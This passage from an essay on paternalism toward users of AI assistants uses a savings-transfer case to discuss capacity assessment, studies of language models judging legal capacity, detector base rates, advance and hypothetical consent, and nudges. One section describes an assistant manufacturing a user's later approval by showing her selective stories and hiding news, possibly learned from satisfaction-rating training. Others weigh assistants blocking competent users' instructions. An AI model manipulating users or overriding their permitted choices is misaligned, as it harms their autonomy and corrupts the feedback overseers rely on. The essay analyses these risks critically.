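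The woman has to compare the same two futures whether she accepts or refuses, so a defender could not convincingly reply that these are different decisions because they have different consequences. The argument from the two mistakes also leaves out that overruling a competent person is worse when more is at stake for her. Taking away someone's say over whether she loses a leg is much worse than taking away her say over a flu jab. Higher stakes therefore do not clearly favour a harder test.

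High stakes do favour a more careful assessment. For a decision about life and death, Appelbaum suggests a structured instrument, such as the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview that takes about 20 minutes. An assessor can take longer and ask a colleague to check her findings without requiring greater ability from the patient. Serious decisions also tend to require a person to understand more. Under the Mental Capacity Act, relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option, so Ana must understand that she could lose all her savings, though she does not have to agree that she will.

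The dispute matters more for an AI assistant than for a doctor. Appelbaum's physician can examine the patient and talk to her nurses and family, but an assistant may have little evidence of incompetence beyond a choice it thinks is bad. Under the risk-relative standard, the loss the assistant predicts would count against Ana twice, because it would be a reason to doubt her competence and would also raise the standard she had to meet. Ana could be calm and healthy and still be judged incompetent just because she rejected the assistant's forecast.

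As one safeguard, the assistant could imagine the same messages ending with a different request. Suppose Ana had written sixty excited messages and then asked to move £40,000 into a government savings account. If the assistant would still doubt her competence, it has evidence about her state of mind. Otherwise, its doubt comes from disagreeing with her, which the unwise-decision rule does not accept as proof that she lacks competence.

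### Deciding for someone who is not competent

A finding of incompetence does not let assessors do whatever they think best. Appelbaum says that, unless the matter is urgent, they should first look for a treatable cause, such as fever, lack of oxygen or sedation. He also advises evaluating the patient at two different times where possible, because her mental state can fluctuate. If she still cannot decide, doctors look first to any instructions she left or any person she named to decide for her. Otherwise they usually turn to her family, and many US states list who comes first, generally the spouse, then adult children, parents and siblings. In an emergency, doctors may treat her on the presumption that a reasonable person would have agreed.

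A decision-maker can use substituted judgement, which means trying to choose what the person herself would have chosen if competent, or a best-interests standard, which means choosing what is best for her. The two standards can give different answers. Suppose that Ana, when well, bets regularly on horses and has often said that she would rather lose money than be bored. Substituted judgement might support sending at least part of the £40,000, while a decision-maker who considered only her financial interests would keep all of it in the bank. Substituted judgement stays closer to Ana's own values, but its accuracy depends on how well the decision-maker knows her.

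In the Mental Capacity Act, "best interests" means something between the two. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, the values that would probably have influenced her, and anything else she would probably have considered. He must involve her as far as he reasonably can, and consult her carers and anyone she has named where that is practicable and appropriate. He must also consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when.

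That last question matters for mania because mania passes. If Ana will probably be able to decide for herself in a few weeks, the best choice for now is usually one that leaves the decision open, as holding the transfer does. Buying bonds with her money would make a new investment decision on her behalf, which would be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose.

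The Act also limits who can take over. A person can appoint only an adult or a trust corporation to make decisions about her property if she loses capacity, so she cannot appoint software. The Act gives some legal protection to people who act for someone they reasonably believe lacks capacity, but only for acts connected with care or treatment, and a blocked bank transfer probably would not count. So even an assistant that was sure Ana was incompetent would have reason to pass the decision to a human.

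### What a model can tell from text

The four abilities are largely apparent in conversation, so a chatbot could in principle test for them. The human standard it would have to beat is modest. In one study that Appelbaum describes, five physicians watched recorded assessments and judged whether each patient was competent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14. Agreement rose to 0.46 when researchers gave physicians specific legal criteria. Researchers in another study estimated that as many as 48% of 302 hospital patients with acute conditions were incompetent to consent to treatment. The teams treating them had noticed only about a quarter of those who were incompetent.

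Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, tested three language models on the cases of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to one hospital for assessment. Forensic specialists turned each file into a short, standardised case description, leaving out the conclusions. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet read each description along with the relevant law and chose among four legal measures or none. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of a board made up of a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a forensic doctor.

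Gemini 3 Pro did best, matching the board in 86.3% of cases. A program that always answered "full guardianship", the most restrictive measure, would have matched it in 65.8%. The models chose full guardianship for 88% to 94% of the people for whom the board chose it (sensitivity), and correctly left out 82% to 90% of everyone else (specificity). A month later, each model gave the same answer at least 94% of the time.

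The models erred mainly on people the board placed in a middle category, for old age, disability or serious illness, where guardianship depends on the person's own request. They matched the board in only about 30% of these cases and most often recommended full guardianship instead. Aydogan and colleagues suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had, though they note that the descriptions did not record whether people had asked for a guardian. The study also differs from Ana's case. Nearly half the people had dementia and about 1% had bipolar disorder, and the models read summaries by specialists who had full medical files, rather than a person's own messages.

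*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three psychiatric interviews. The models read the transcripts, the clinicians watched the videos, and both rated 100 symptoms and signs as present, absent or impossible to assess. A panel of three experts supplied the reference answers. For the manic patient, GPT-5.1 agreed with the panel on 76% of items and the average clinician agreed on 68%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the patient with schizophrenia, the figures were 60% and 58%.

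The transcripts left out some of what the clinicians could see. Nine of the items, including motor restlessness and rapidly shifting emotion, depend on watching the patient, and GPT-5.1 rated these impossible to assess in 17 of 27 instances. That is a sensible response to a transcript. The clinicians more often erred the other way, reading too much into what they saw. But the transcripts came from interviews in which a professional had asked the right questions, while Ana's messages contain only what she chose to write. A person with symptoms can also still be competent to decide.

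A model that describes a person accurately may still make a poor decision about them. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues asked seven models and 35 physicians and psychologists to rate how well patients functioned and decide whether they were eligible for support. In both groups, the ratings were not significantly associated with the decisions. The models reported more intellectual humility than the experts, but this was unrelated to how consistent the models were. An assistant that says it is unsure about a user has therefore not shown that it is judging them carefully.

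*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* acknowledges that capacity may seem poorly suited to computers, because it has no universal objective standard and decisions are so personal. It answers that language models can take account of billions of variables at once. That does not solve the main difficulty, which is that, as Appelbaum writes, there is no clear standard against which to measure clinicians' findings. The Turkish models' results could only show agreement with a board, and another board might have decided some cases differently.

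Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986), in *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence*, warn that incompetence in mania, depression and paranoia can be subtle enough to deceive both assessors and courts. If Ana were manic, she might still summarise the regulator's notice faultlessly and explain her reasons fluently. Any failure would probably lie in her appreciation of her own situation, and an assistant would need to know something about that situation to notice it.

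In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue against sorting users into vulnerable groups, but they make a partial exception for minors. They think the main risk to a child is that a chatbot will shape what she expects of relationships before she is able to question it. This often leaves no trace in the conversation, so her age is the only warning, and a well-written message does not show that its author is an adult.

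### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company has a better detector than any of these. It flags 90% of incompetent users (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of competent ones (a specificity of 99%). Suppose also that 7 users in 10,000 are incompetent to make the decision in front of them.

Of a million users, 700 would then be incompetent, and the detector would flag 630 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,300 competent users, or 9,993 people. Only about 6% of the 10,623 people flagged would be incompetent, because competent users outnumber incompetent ones by more than a thousand to one.

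The rate of 7 in 10,000 has some basis in published data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, estimates that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts that at about 560,000 of some 800 million weekly users, and adds that OpenAI considers its figures rough.

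People who show signs of illness may still be competent, however. If half of them could make the decision in question, about the proportion Appelbaum reports for hospital patients with acute schizophrenia, the rate of incompetence from these illnesses would fall to 3.5 in 10,000. Counting other causes, such as dementia, would raise the rate. The table gives the result for several assumptions, including the best sensitivity and specificity that Aydogan and colleagues measured.

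| Assumptions | Incompetent users flagged, per million | Competent users flagged, per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10,000 incompetent; 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |
| 3.5 in 10,000 incompetent; same detector | 315 | 9,997 | 3.1% |
| 7 in 10,000 incompetent; 94% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 658 | 99,930 | 0.7% |
| 65.8% incompetent, treating the court cases that needed full guardianship as incompetent; 94% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 618,520 | 34,200 | 94.8% |

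The last two rows describe the same detector. It looks excellent among people a court already had reason to send for assessment, but it is nearly useless for screening everyone. A company that quoted the accuracy from a hospital study would be very misleading about how well its product works on ordinary customers.

Checking single messages would produce an even higher share of false alarms, because OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages show these signs. At that rate, the detector with 99% specificity would raise about 111 false alarms for each true one. If 7 in 10,000 users are incompetent and the detector catches 90% of them, its specificity would have to reach about 99.94% for half of all flagged users to be incompetent.

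A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the assistant asks every flagged user the questions about the four abilities, and this test also has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Of the 630 incompetent users flagged, 567 fail it, as do about 100 of the 9,993 competent ones, so 85% of those who fail are incompetent. But the two tests may well share mistakes, since a competent user who writes in a breathless style could fail both. If the second test wrongly failed 10% of the competent users flagged by the first, the share would drop to 36%. Evaluating the user at two different times, as Appelbaum advises for patients, would make the tests more independent, as would replacing the second test with a human assessor.

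Human assessors would be expensive at this scale. The detector would flag about 8.5 million of 800 million weekly users. Interviewing each for 20 minutes would take about 2.8 million hours a week, the work of around 70,000 full-time staff. A company could afford interviews only if it limited them to decisions like Ana's, in which someone stands to lose a great deal.

### Ana's sixty messages

If the detector flags Ana and the assistant knows nothing else about her, there is about a 6% chance that she is incompetent. That is far below the balance of probabilities. Blocking every flagged transfer would deny 16 competent people control of their savings for each incompetent person it protected.

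The assistant also knows that Ana is trying to move all her savings at once. Perhaps 2% of the people who do this late in the evening are incompetent, in which case a flag from the same detector would raise the probability that she is incompetent to about 65%. But nobody has measured that 2%, and a company could reach almost any answer by comparing her with a different group. The size of the transfer is a fair reason to look more closely at Ana, but if it were the main evidence of her incompetence, the assistant would again be treating a risky choice as a symptom.

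Even at 6%, the assistant has good reason to take mild steps: asking the four questions, offering to call someone she trusts, and holding the transfer until morning. If a short delay costs a competent person £50, as in the earlier calculation, and saves an incompetent one £20,000, it is worth imposing on everyone the detector flags. In practice it would save less, since a manic episode usually lasts longer than a night. But the delay lets the assistant assess her again later and gives the bank time to find someone on staff who can talk to her.

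Phoning Ana's sister without asking Ana is a more serious step. For each family that learned of a real crisis, sixteen would hear from a bank that a healthy relative might be mentally ill. Xu and colleagues warn that calling someone vulnerable stigmatises her, and that the label is then used to justify overriding her own account of what she needs. They want the system to respond to the situation it can observe and drop its assessment when that situation ends. That means the bank should not keep a note that Ana is unstable and consult it when she applies for a mortgage in the spring.

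Suppose she answers the questions by saying that the firm cannot fail because she controls its share price with her thoughts. She understands the notice but does not appreciate that it applies to her. This is direct evidence of incompetence, and it would be just as strong if she had asked to buy government bonds. The assistant should then keep the money where it is, tell her what it is doing and why, and pass the case to a person who can assess her properly.

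Suppose instead that she says she has been up all night with a new baby, summarises the regulator's warning correctly, and explains that she can live on her salary if she loses the money. She might still be manic and good at hiding it. If she gives the same account in the morning, the only remaining evidence of incompetence is the investment itself, and the assistant should send the money.

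## Consent given in advance, presumed, or given afterwards

In the third version of the savings case, Ana lost £3,000 a month ago on a tip from an online forum. The next morning she wrote to the assistant, "If I ever try to put all my savings into one investment in an evening, block it, whatever I say." Tonight she tells it to send the £40,000. If her earlier message still counts as consent, blocking the transfer would not be paternalism on Dworkin's definition. But her two instructions conflict, and the assistant can follow only one.

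### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. A Ulysses contract is an agreement in which someone asks others to overrule her later wishes.

In psychiatry, a person can use a self-binding directive to agree in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment during a future crisis (*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*). The person draws it up with her treatment team, one of whom also signs it, and she cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people have completed one and that compulsory care rarely relies on them.

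Many people who might use a self-binding directive support the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people through the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 565 whose reasons they analysed, 463 (82%) endorsed the directives, and 89% of those supporters mentioned that illness distorts their thinking. Another 65 (12%) rejected the idea, and 26 of them said their thinking when unwell was still valid. Only about 6% of the charity's mailing list completed the survey, so the 82% may not reflect what patients in general think. The survey does show that hundreds of people with first-hand experience of the illness want others to be able to overrule them.

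A directive does the most good early in an episode, before a manic person has emptied her bank account, but she may still be competent then. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* says that these contracts are usually meant to take effect when the patient is most likely still legally competent, and Gergel and colleagues identify this as the main concern about them. Doctors who wait until she has clearly lost competence may be too late to prevent the harm, but if they act sooner, they are overruling a competent adult because of what she said when she was well.

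### Software that stops drunken messages

People can make similar agreements with software about smaller matters. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) describes someone who knows he tends to send regrettable messages when drunk. Before going out, he installs a program that won't let him send anything unless he can solve some simple maths problems. Another example is an older person who, in a calm moment, sets up a system that disconnects scam calls or stops her buying gift cards after a suspicious message. London and Heidari consider such systems permissible because users set them up themselves to prevent behaviour they can foresee, and because the restrictions are limited in duration and extent.

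London and Heidari describe the drunk man's conflict with two functions. The function *v* represents a person's considered values and scores each way of living separately on each of her life goals. The function *u* represents any other preference she might act on, such as a sudden strong desire. Choosing by *u* is harmless when she is picking a pencil. When the choice is momentous and *u* diverges from *v*, they call choosing by *u* a breakdown in her agency. The drunk man's desire to send the message belongs to *u*, but he installed the program to protect the values in *v*.

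Because *v* gives a list of scores instead of a single total, it can't always rank two options. Suppose Ana's goals are security and adventure, and she scores keeping her savings at 8 for security and 2 for adventure, and investing them at 3 and 7. Neither option is better on both goals, so either could belong to a good life for her. London and Heidari hold that nobody may take away such an option without leaving another that is at least as good on every goal, so permanently blocking her from investing would be wrong. If security were her only goal, keeping the money would win by 8 to 3, and the block would not take away anything she would want for considered reasons. An assistant that had seen only her cautious bank records could easily miss that she also wants adventure.

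Even when an interference takes away nothing of that kind, London and Heidari think it needs a justification if the person is a competent adult. They set four conditions:

1. The interferer knows what she would choose if she were well informed and guided by her considered values.
2. She is ignorant of some fact that would lead her to that choice.
3. Nobody can give her the information in time for her to choose for herself.
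4. The burdens of the interference do not outweigh the risks of leaving her alone.

In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and his friend drags him off. She would have violated the fourth condition if she had injured him or stopped the train from leaving.

The program for drunken messages doesn't fit these conditions very well. The man knows whom he is writing to and what he is saying, and he might send the message even if a friend reminded him that he would regret it. He has the information he needs but lacks sober judgement, so the program's main justification must be that he asked for it. An assistant that guessed he was drunk and blocked his messages unasked would not have that justification. London and Heidari warn that people often misjudge what others value, and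 want designers to keep paternalism to a minimum.

### Last month's instruction and tonight's

An assistant should normally follow a user's latest instruction. If Ana asks for a blue sofa on Monday and a green one on Tuesday, it should order the green one. But if an assistant always followed the latest instruction, users could not commit themselves in advance, because they would cancel the commitment just when it was needed. Always following the earlier instruction isn't the solution either, since a 25-year-old could then lock away her money until she died.

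It makes more sense to ask whether tonight is the kind of occasion Ana had in mind. She predicted that she would be tempted one evening and argue about it. If it is 11 p.m. and she is back on the same forum, saying the offer closes at midnight, her earlier message describes the situation almost exactly. Her insistence counts for less than usual because she predicted that too.

But Ana may have changed her mind for good reasons. Suppose she inherited £300,000 last week. The £40,000 is now a small part of what she owns, so the message no longer applies, and the assistant can confirm the inheritance by checking her balance. A change in her attitude to risk would be much harder to confirm. If the assistant judged whether her new reasons were good enough, it would be applying its own standards to her choice again. A fraudster could also coach her to give a convincing explanation.

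Waiting is a better way than arguing to find out whether Ana still needs the protection she asked for. She was worried about what she might do in an evening. If the assistant holds the money overnight and shows her last month's message, and she gives the same instruction at lunchtime, she is no longer in the state she wanted protection from. The assistant should then send the money without making her defend her reasons. A psychiatric directive works in much the same way, because it binds the person during a crisis and leaves her free to change it once she is well. Similarly, the British scheme GAMSTOP lets people block themselves from licensed gambling websites for a fixed period that they cannot cut short.

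The overnight hold might make Ana miss the offer. Without her message, that would be a serious loss for the assistant to impose on a competent adult, but she accepted that risk when she asked for a block "whatever I say". She asked only for a block on a transfer, so the assistant has no permission to buy bonds with the money or lie about where it went, even if doing so might protect her. The assistant should have asked her last month how the block should end. She might have chosen a 48-hour wait or named a sister who could lift it.

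### Why accepting the terms of service is too general

Suppose Ana had never written that message, but had accepted terms of service that let the assistant "delay or decline any instruction where this is in the user's interests". The company might argue that she had consented in advance to having her instruction blocked.

Ana wrote her message in response to a particular loss, and it covered only one kind of transaction at one time of day. The company's clause covers every instruction for as long as she uses the product, and it lets the company decide what her interests are. Kühler points out that usually nobody reads the fine print. Even if Ana had read every word, she would not have learned that the assistant might hold back £40,000 because it judged an investment unwise. If the clause counted as consent, any company could avoid the charge of paternalism by adding a sentence to its terms,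 however tightly its product controlled people.

The clause at least warns users that the assistant may refuse them. To get more specific consent, the company could ask each new user whether she wants a hold on large transfers, how large a transfer must be to trigger it, and how long it should last. Someone who says no has also made a decision, and the assistant should respect it.

### Dworkin's insurance policy

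Most people never leave an instruction like Ana's, so some philosophers turn to hypothetical consent, the agreement a person would give if she were informed and thinking clearly. Gerald Dworkin used it in an early essay, also called *Paternalism* (1972). He argues that people know they are prone to ignorance, temptation and weakness of will, and that some decisions are dangerous and hard to reverse. They would therefore be prudent to take out a kind of insurance by giving others a limited power to protect them from themselves. In his view, an interference is justified if fully rational people would accept it as part of that policy.

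Dworkin's later encyclopedia entry gives two examples of what such a policy might cover. Since anyone can become depressed, everyone might agree to let others briefly prevent a suicide, find out whether the person is depressed, and try to treat her. People also tend to undervalue future benefits, so they might agree to a law requiring them to wear seat belts.

This insurance takes away some freedom, so a sensible person would check whether the protection was worth the loss. Ana might well accept a one-night hold on any transfer of her entire savings. She would probably refuse to let an assistant permanently block every investment it expected to fail, because she could then never act on her own judgement when the two disagreed. Dworkin likewise places the burden of proof on those who want to interfere, and requires them to use a less restrictive method if there is one, even if it costs more.

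### Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent

The obvious objection to Gerald Dworkin's insurance policy is that nobody agreed to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, no relation to Gerald, objected similarly that the hypothetical contract in John Rawls's theory of justice was no contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, since learning that there would have been water in other circumstances does not relieve thirst.

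Hypothetical consent may also be redundant. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, and her doctor says she would have agreed to it. She would have agreed because she wants to live, perhaps to finish a book or see her children grow up. Those reasons already seem to justify the transfusion, so her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

Enoch replies that the doctor doesn't need to know which of these reasons she has. The transfusion is permissible because she would have agreed, whether out of love for her children or fear of death. He supports this with the case of a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. She would benefit from surviving as much as the first patient and is equally unable to consent or refuse. Yet giving her blood seems more troubling, and the natural explanation is that she would have said no.

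Enoch answers the objection that hypothetical consent is no consent by asking why actual consent matters. One reason is that people should be able to live by their deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation. Another is that they should have the final say over certain matters, which he calls sovereignty.

Enoch illustrates nonalienation with another unconscious patient, who would have refused the transfusion because he is afraid of needles. The Christian Scientist would also have refused, but her faith is part of who she is, whereas this man may wish he weren't afraid. Enoch thinks doctors may give the man blood, but that giving it to her would be an assault on her self. He argues that when nonalienation is the concern, hypothetical consent can substitute for actual consent if the imagined conditions bring out the person's deep commitments and filter out desires she would rather not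 have.

To illustrate sovereignty, Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but it is his dinner. If he insists, it makes no difference that he would have decided otherwise under other conditions.

Ana's savings are hers in the same way. When she is awake and telling the assistant to send the money, it cannot count a calmer Ana's hypothetical agreement to a block as her consent. Hypothetical consent is more useful when nobody can ask her. If the payment is scheduled for 3 a.m. and Ana is asleep, the assistant can reasonably assume that she would want to read the regulator's notice first.

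Enoch does not treat sovereignty as absolute. He isn't sure it would be wrong to give the blood to a conscious patient who refused it because he feared needles. But that patient would die without it, whereas Ana would lose money.

He also cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. An assistant that can ask Ana likewise has little excuse for guessing what she would say.

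When an assistant claims that a user would agree if she had read the notice, it can test the claim by showing her the notice. The claim that she would agree if she were rational is much easier to abuse, because the assistant could treat any disagreement with its forecast as irrational. Enoch suspects that the redundancy objection is also harder to answer when the claim is about rationality, since asking what a rational person would accept may just be a way of asking which reasons are good.

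### Approval afterwards

Parents often restrict their children, hoping the children will one day be glad of it. In his 1972 essay, Dworkin describes this as a bet on the child's later agreement and calls it future-oriented consent. Someone could extend this idea to adults and argue that interference is justified if the person will endorse it afterwards. Unlike hypothetical consent, this is approval the person actually gives. The idea has some support in psychiatry. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment was justified.

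When the assistant blocks the transfer, however, it can only predict what Ana will think later. Her reaction will also depend on luck. She will probably thank the assistant if the firm collapses in March and be furious if the investment triples, although the assistant did the same thing on the same evidence.

Enoch doubts that later feelings settle the matter. The Christian Scientist in his example might wake up after a transfusion happy to be alive, if her religion forbids her to accept one but does not regard having had one as bad. He thinks overriding her would still be worse than overriding the patient who fears needles.

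### How an assistant could produce the approval

A surgeon who operates on someone without consent has little control over what the patient thinks of it a year later. An assistant that talks to its user every day has far more. Suppose it does two things:

1. It blocks Ana's transfer, and she is angry.
2. For the next two months, it shows her stories about ruined investors, leaves out the news that her chosen investment has risen by 30%, and praises her whenever she describes herself as careful.

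By the end, Ana says she is glad the assistant stopped her, and she means it. Suppose it had sent the money instead, then spent two months showing her stories about people who got rich by taking risks. She might have been just as glad it hadn't stopped her. If the assistant can win her approval either way, her approval can't show which choice was right.

Selective news would make Ana's thanks weaker evidence that the block served her considered values. Suppose there is an even chance that it did. If the assistant leaves her opinions alone, she will approve 80% of the time when the block served her values and 30% of the time when it did not. Her thanks would then raise the chance that it served them from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If two months of selective news raise those approval rates to 96% and 90%, her thanks would raise the chance only to about 52%. A complaint would still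 be informative, because it would put the chance that the block did not serve her values at about 71%, compared with 78% if the assistant had left her opinions alone.

This can happen without anyone planning it. A company might train its assistant to earn high satisfaction ratings, and the assistant might learn that people give higher ratings once they have come to agree with its decisions. Language models can be very persuasive, and Ana may not notice the influence. Xu and colleagues describe a risk that an AI companion will shape people's decisions without their realising it. They argue that harm often comes from the whole course of a relationship, even when each message looks harmless. Someone who checked the assistant's messages to Ana one at a time might find only accurate stories and kind remarks.

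London and Heidari treat a person's considered values as fixed in their model, so they do not say whether to judge an interference by the values she held before it or by those she has afterwards.

### Judging how the approval came about

Since an assistant can manufacture a user's approval, Ana's thanks should count only if they came about in the right way. Asking whether she endorses her new attitude would not be enough, because an assistant that can make her more cautious can also make her proud of being cautious. Enoch uses this kind of endorsement, which he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, to distinguish a deep commitment from a passing fear.

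Another approach is to judge the block by the values Ana had before it. The assistant could not benefit from changing her values afterwards, and an outsider could read what she wrote at the time. But people's values change for good reasons too. If Ana had been manic that evening and had since recovered, her later view would deserve more weight than her earlier one. If she had already used the assistant for a year, it might have shaped her earlier values as well.

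The philosopher John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes a test that allows for good changes. He asks whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to it. To apply this to Ana, someone could show her a record of the stories the assistant had chosen and the news it had left out. Her approval would count for very little if she felt tricked, but for more if she said she had wanted help to become more careful. Christman also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect on the process, which is hard to establish if the assistant has spent months encouraging her to trust it. At the very least, someone other than the assistant should show her the record.

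Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, examines why consent is often suspect despite its importance. In discussing adaptive preferences, which people form to fit their limited options, he suggests that a preference may not be autonomous if injustice shaped it. On this approach, Ana's approval would be suspect because the assistant wronged her by hiding relevant news, whether or not she now minds. The test becomes circular if the only possible wrong is the block itself, because her approval was supposed to settle whether the block wronged her. It works better when people can judge the assistant's later conduct separately from the block.

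A company could also measure its assistant's influence directly. It could randomly divide the users whose transfers it had blocked into two groups, and have the assistant avoid the subject of investments with one group for two months. If 40% of that group later approved of the block, compared with 85% of the others, the assistant's messages would probably explain most of the gap. Some of those messages might have been fair and informative, so the company would still have to read them. The company would also not learn whether Ana would have approved without them.

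None of these tests could give the assistant permission on the night of the transfer, because Ana has not yet approved of anything. They could help the company decide whether to keep blocking transfers like hers, as long as it also counts the people who complained or stopped using the assistant.

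## Libertarian paternalism and steering without removing options

In the fourth version of the savings case, Ana has read the regulator's warning, understands it, and wants the gamble anyway. She has never asked the assistant to restrain her. The assistant therefore can't justify overriding her by appealing to ignorance, incompetence or consent. It could still make her less likely to go through with the transfer while leaving that option open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call this kind of steering libertarian paternalism. They think even people who care a great deal about freedom of choice should accept it.

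### The cafeteria and the pension plan

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director has to put the food in some order. She could choose the order she thinks best for her customers, choose at random, try to make everyone as obese as possible, or try to give people what they would have picked anyway. The last option may not be available, although it sounds the most respectful, because if people's picks depend on the order, there may be no earlier preference for her to copy. In that case, she may as well arrange the food for their benefit.

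The argument also depends on people making mistakes that someone else could foresee. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study in which employees compared the retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled investment portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

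Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) gave the method its popular name. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. Sunstein explains that the book's central aim was to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". Opting out must be easy, so that anyone the designer has misjudged can ignore the nudge.

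Pension enrolment is the standard example. Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k), and workers traditionally had to fill in a form to join. Some employers instead enrolled every new worker who did not opt out. In one study that Sunstein and Thaler cite, the change raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86%. Nobody had to save, and the employer needed some rule for people who never returned the form. Making everyone choose also raised enrolment, though by less, and is itself paternalistic towards people who would rather not decide.

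The same research shows how a default can steer people toward poor choices. Most of the automatically enrolled workers kept the default contribution of 3% of their pay, a rate that fewer than 1% of earlier recruits had chosen. Most also left all their money in the default fund, a safe, low-return money market fund. Fewer than 1% of workers had put everything there when they had to pick for themselves.

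An essay in Cato Unbound, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a way of framing the debate, because people tend to accept the description they are given. The objection has some force, since the cafeteria director must put the food in some order but could choose alphabetical order. The argument from inevitability also applies to very few of the things an AI assistant might do. A menu of funds has to list one of them first, but an assistant doesn't have to delay a transfer or argue against it.

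Sunstein and Thaler call any attempt to influence people's choices for their own good "paternalistic". Gerald Dworkin uses the word more narrowly. He requires an interference with liberty or autonomy, and putting the salad before the cake in a cafeteria may not be one. Some of the dispute over whether nudges are paternalistic is therefore only about what the word means.

### How much nudges change behaviour

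Few nudges produce a rise close to 37 points. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies covering over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, this would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people who weren't nudged, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

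Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, which inflates an average like this. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their corrected average was 0.04 standard deviations, enough to put the average nudged person ahead of about 52% of people who were not nudged, and the evidence did not clearly favour a small effect over none. But the results varied so much between studies that some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

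Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem by using trials that nobody had selected for publication. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), they obtained the records of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two American "nudge units", teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in trials from academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, as the units mostly sent letters and emails and rarely changed a default.

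Defaults are powerful because people who do nothing end up with the designer's choice. But Ana has already ordered a transfer. If the assistant fills in £4,000 and she isn't paying attention, she may send the wrong amount, but the default probably won't change her mind.

### Waiting periods and the people who impose them

A waiting period also influences a choice without forbidding it, and many people would expect it to replace harsher rules. If Ana has slept on her decision, there seems to be less reason to stop her. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026) tested whether people who make rules for others think this way.

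He asked 2,702 American adults to make rules for someone playing a game with 25 boxes. Each box the player opens earns $20, but one of the 25, chosen at random, wipes out everything. A player who opens *k* boxes earns an average of 20*k* × (25 − *k*)/25 dollars, which peaks at about $125 for 12 or 13 boxes. A player who opens all 25 gets nothing.

Every rule-maker could cap the number of boxes. For some rule-makers, the player had to decide at once. For others, she had to wait a day, or could decide at once and revise her choice the next day. The remaining rule-makers decided whether to make her wait.

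On average, the rule-makers thought a player should open 9.6 boxes but set the cap at 17.5, which left her considerable room to disagree. They expected a player who had waited a day to open about one box fewer than one who decided at once, but they gave her almost no extra freedom, with an average cap of 17.7 boxes instead of 17.4. Grossmann calculates that the data are about 12 times more probable if waiting made no difference to the cap than if it did.

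Rule-makers who could impose a wait used it in addition to the cap. About 39% made the player wait, and the share who restricted her in some way rose from 68% to 78%. They had nothing to lose by adding rules, which may have encouraged this, and people feel less strongly about a game with boxes than about a gun purchase or a medical decision. Grossmann studied the rule-makers and had only four real players, so his results don't show whether waiting improves anyone's choices. But they do give reason to worry that a company that lets its assistant delay transfers may go on blocking just as many as before.

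### Choice engines

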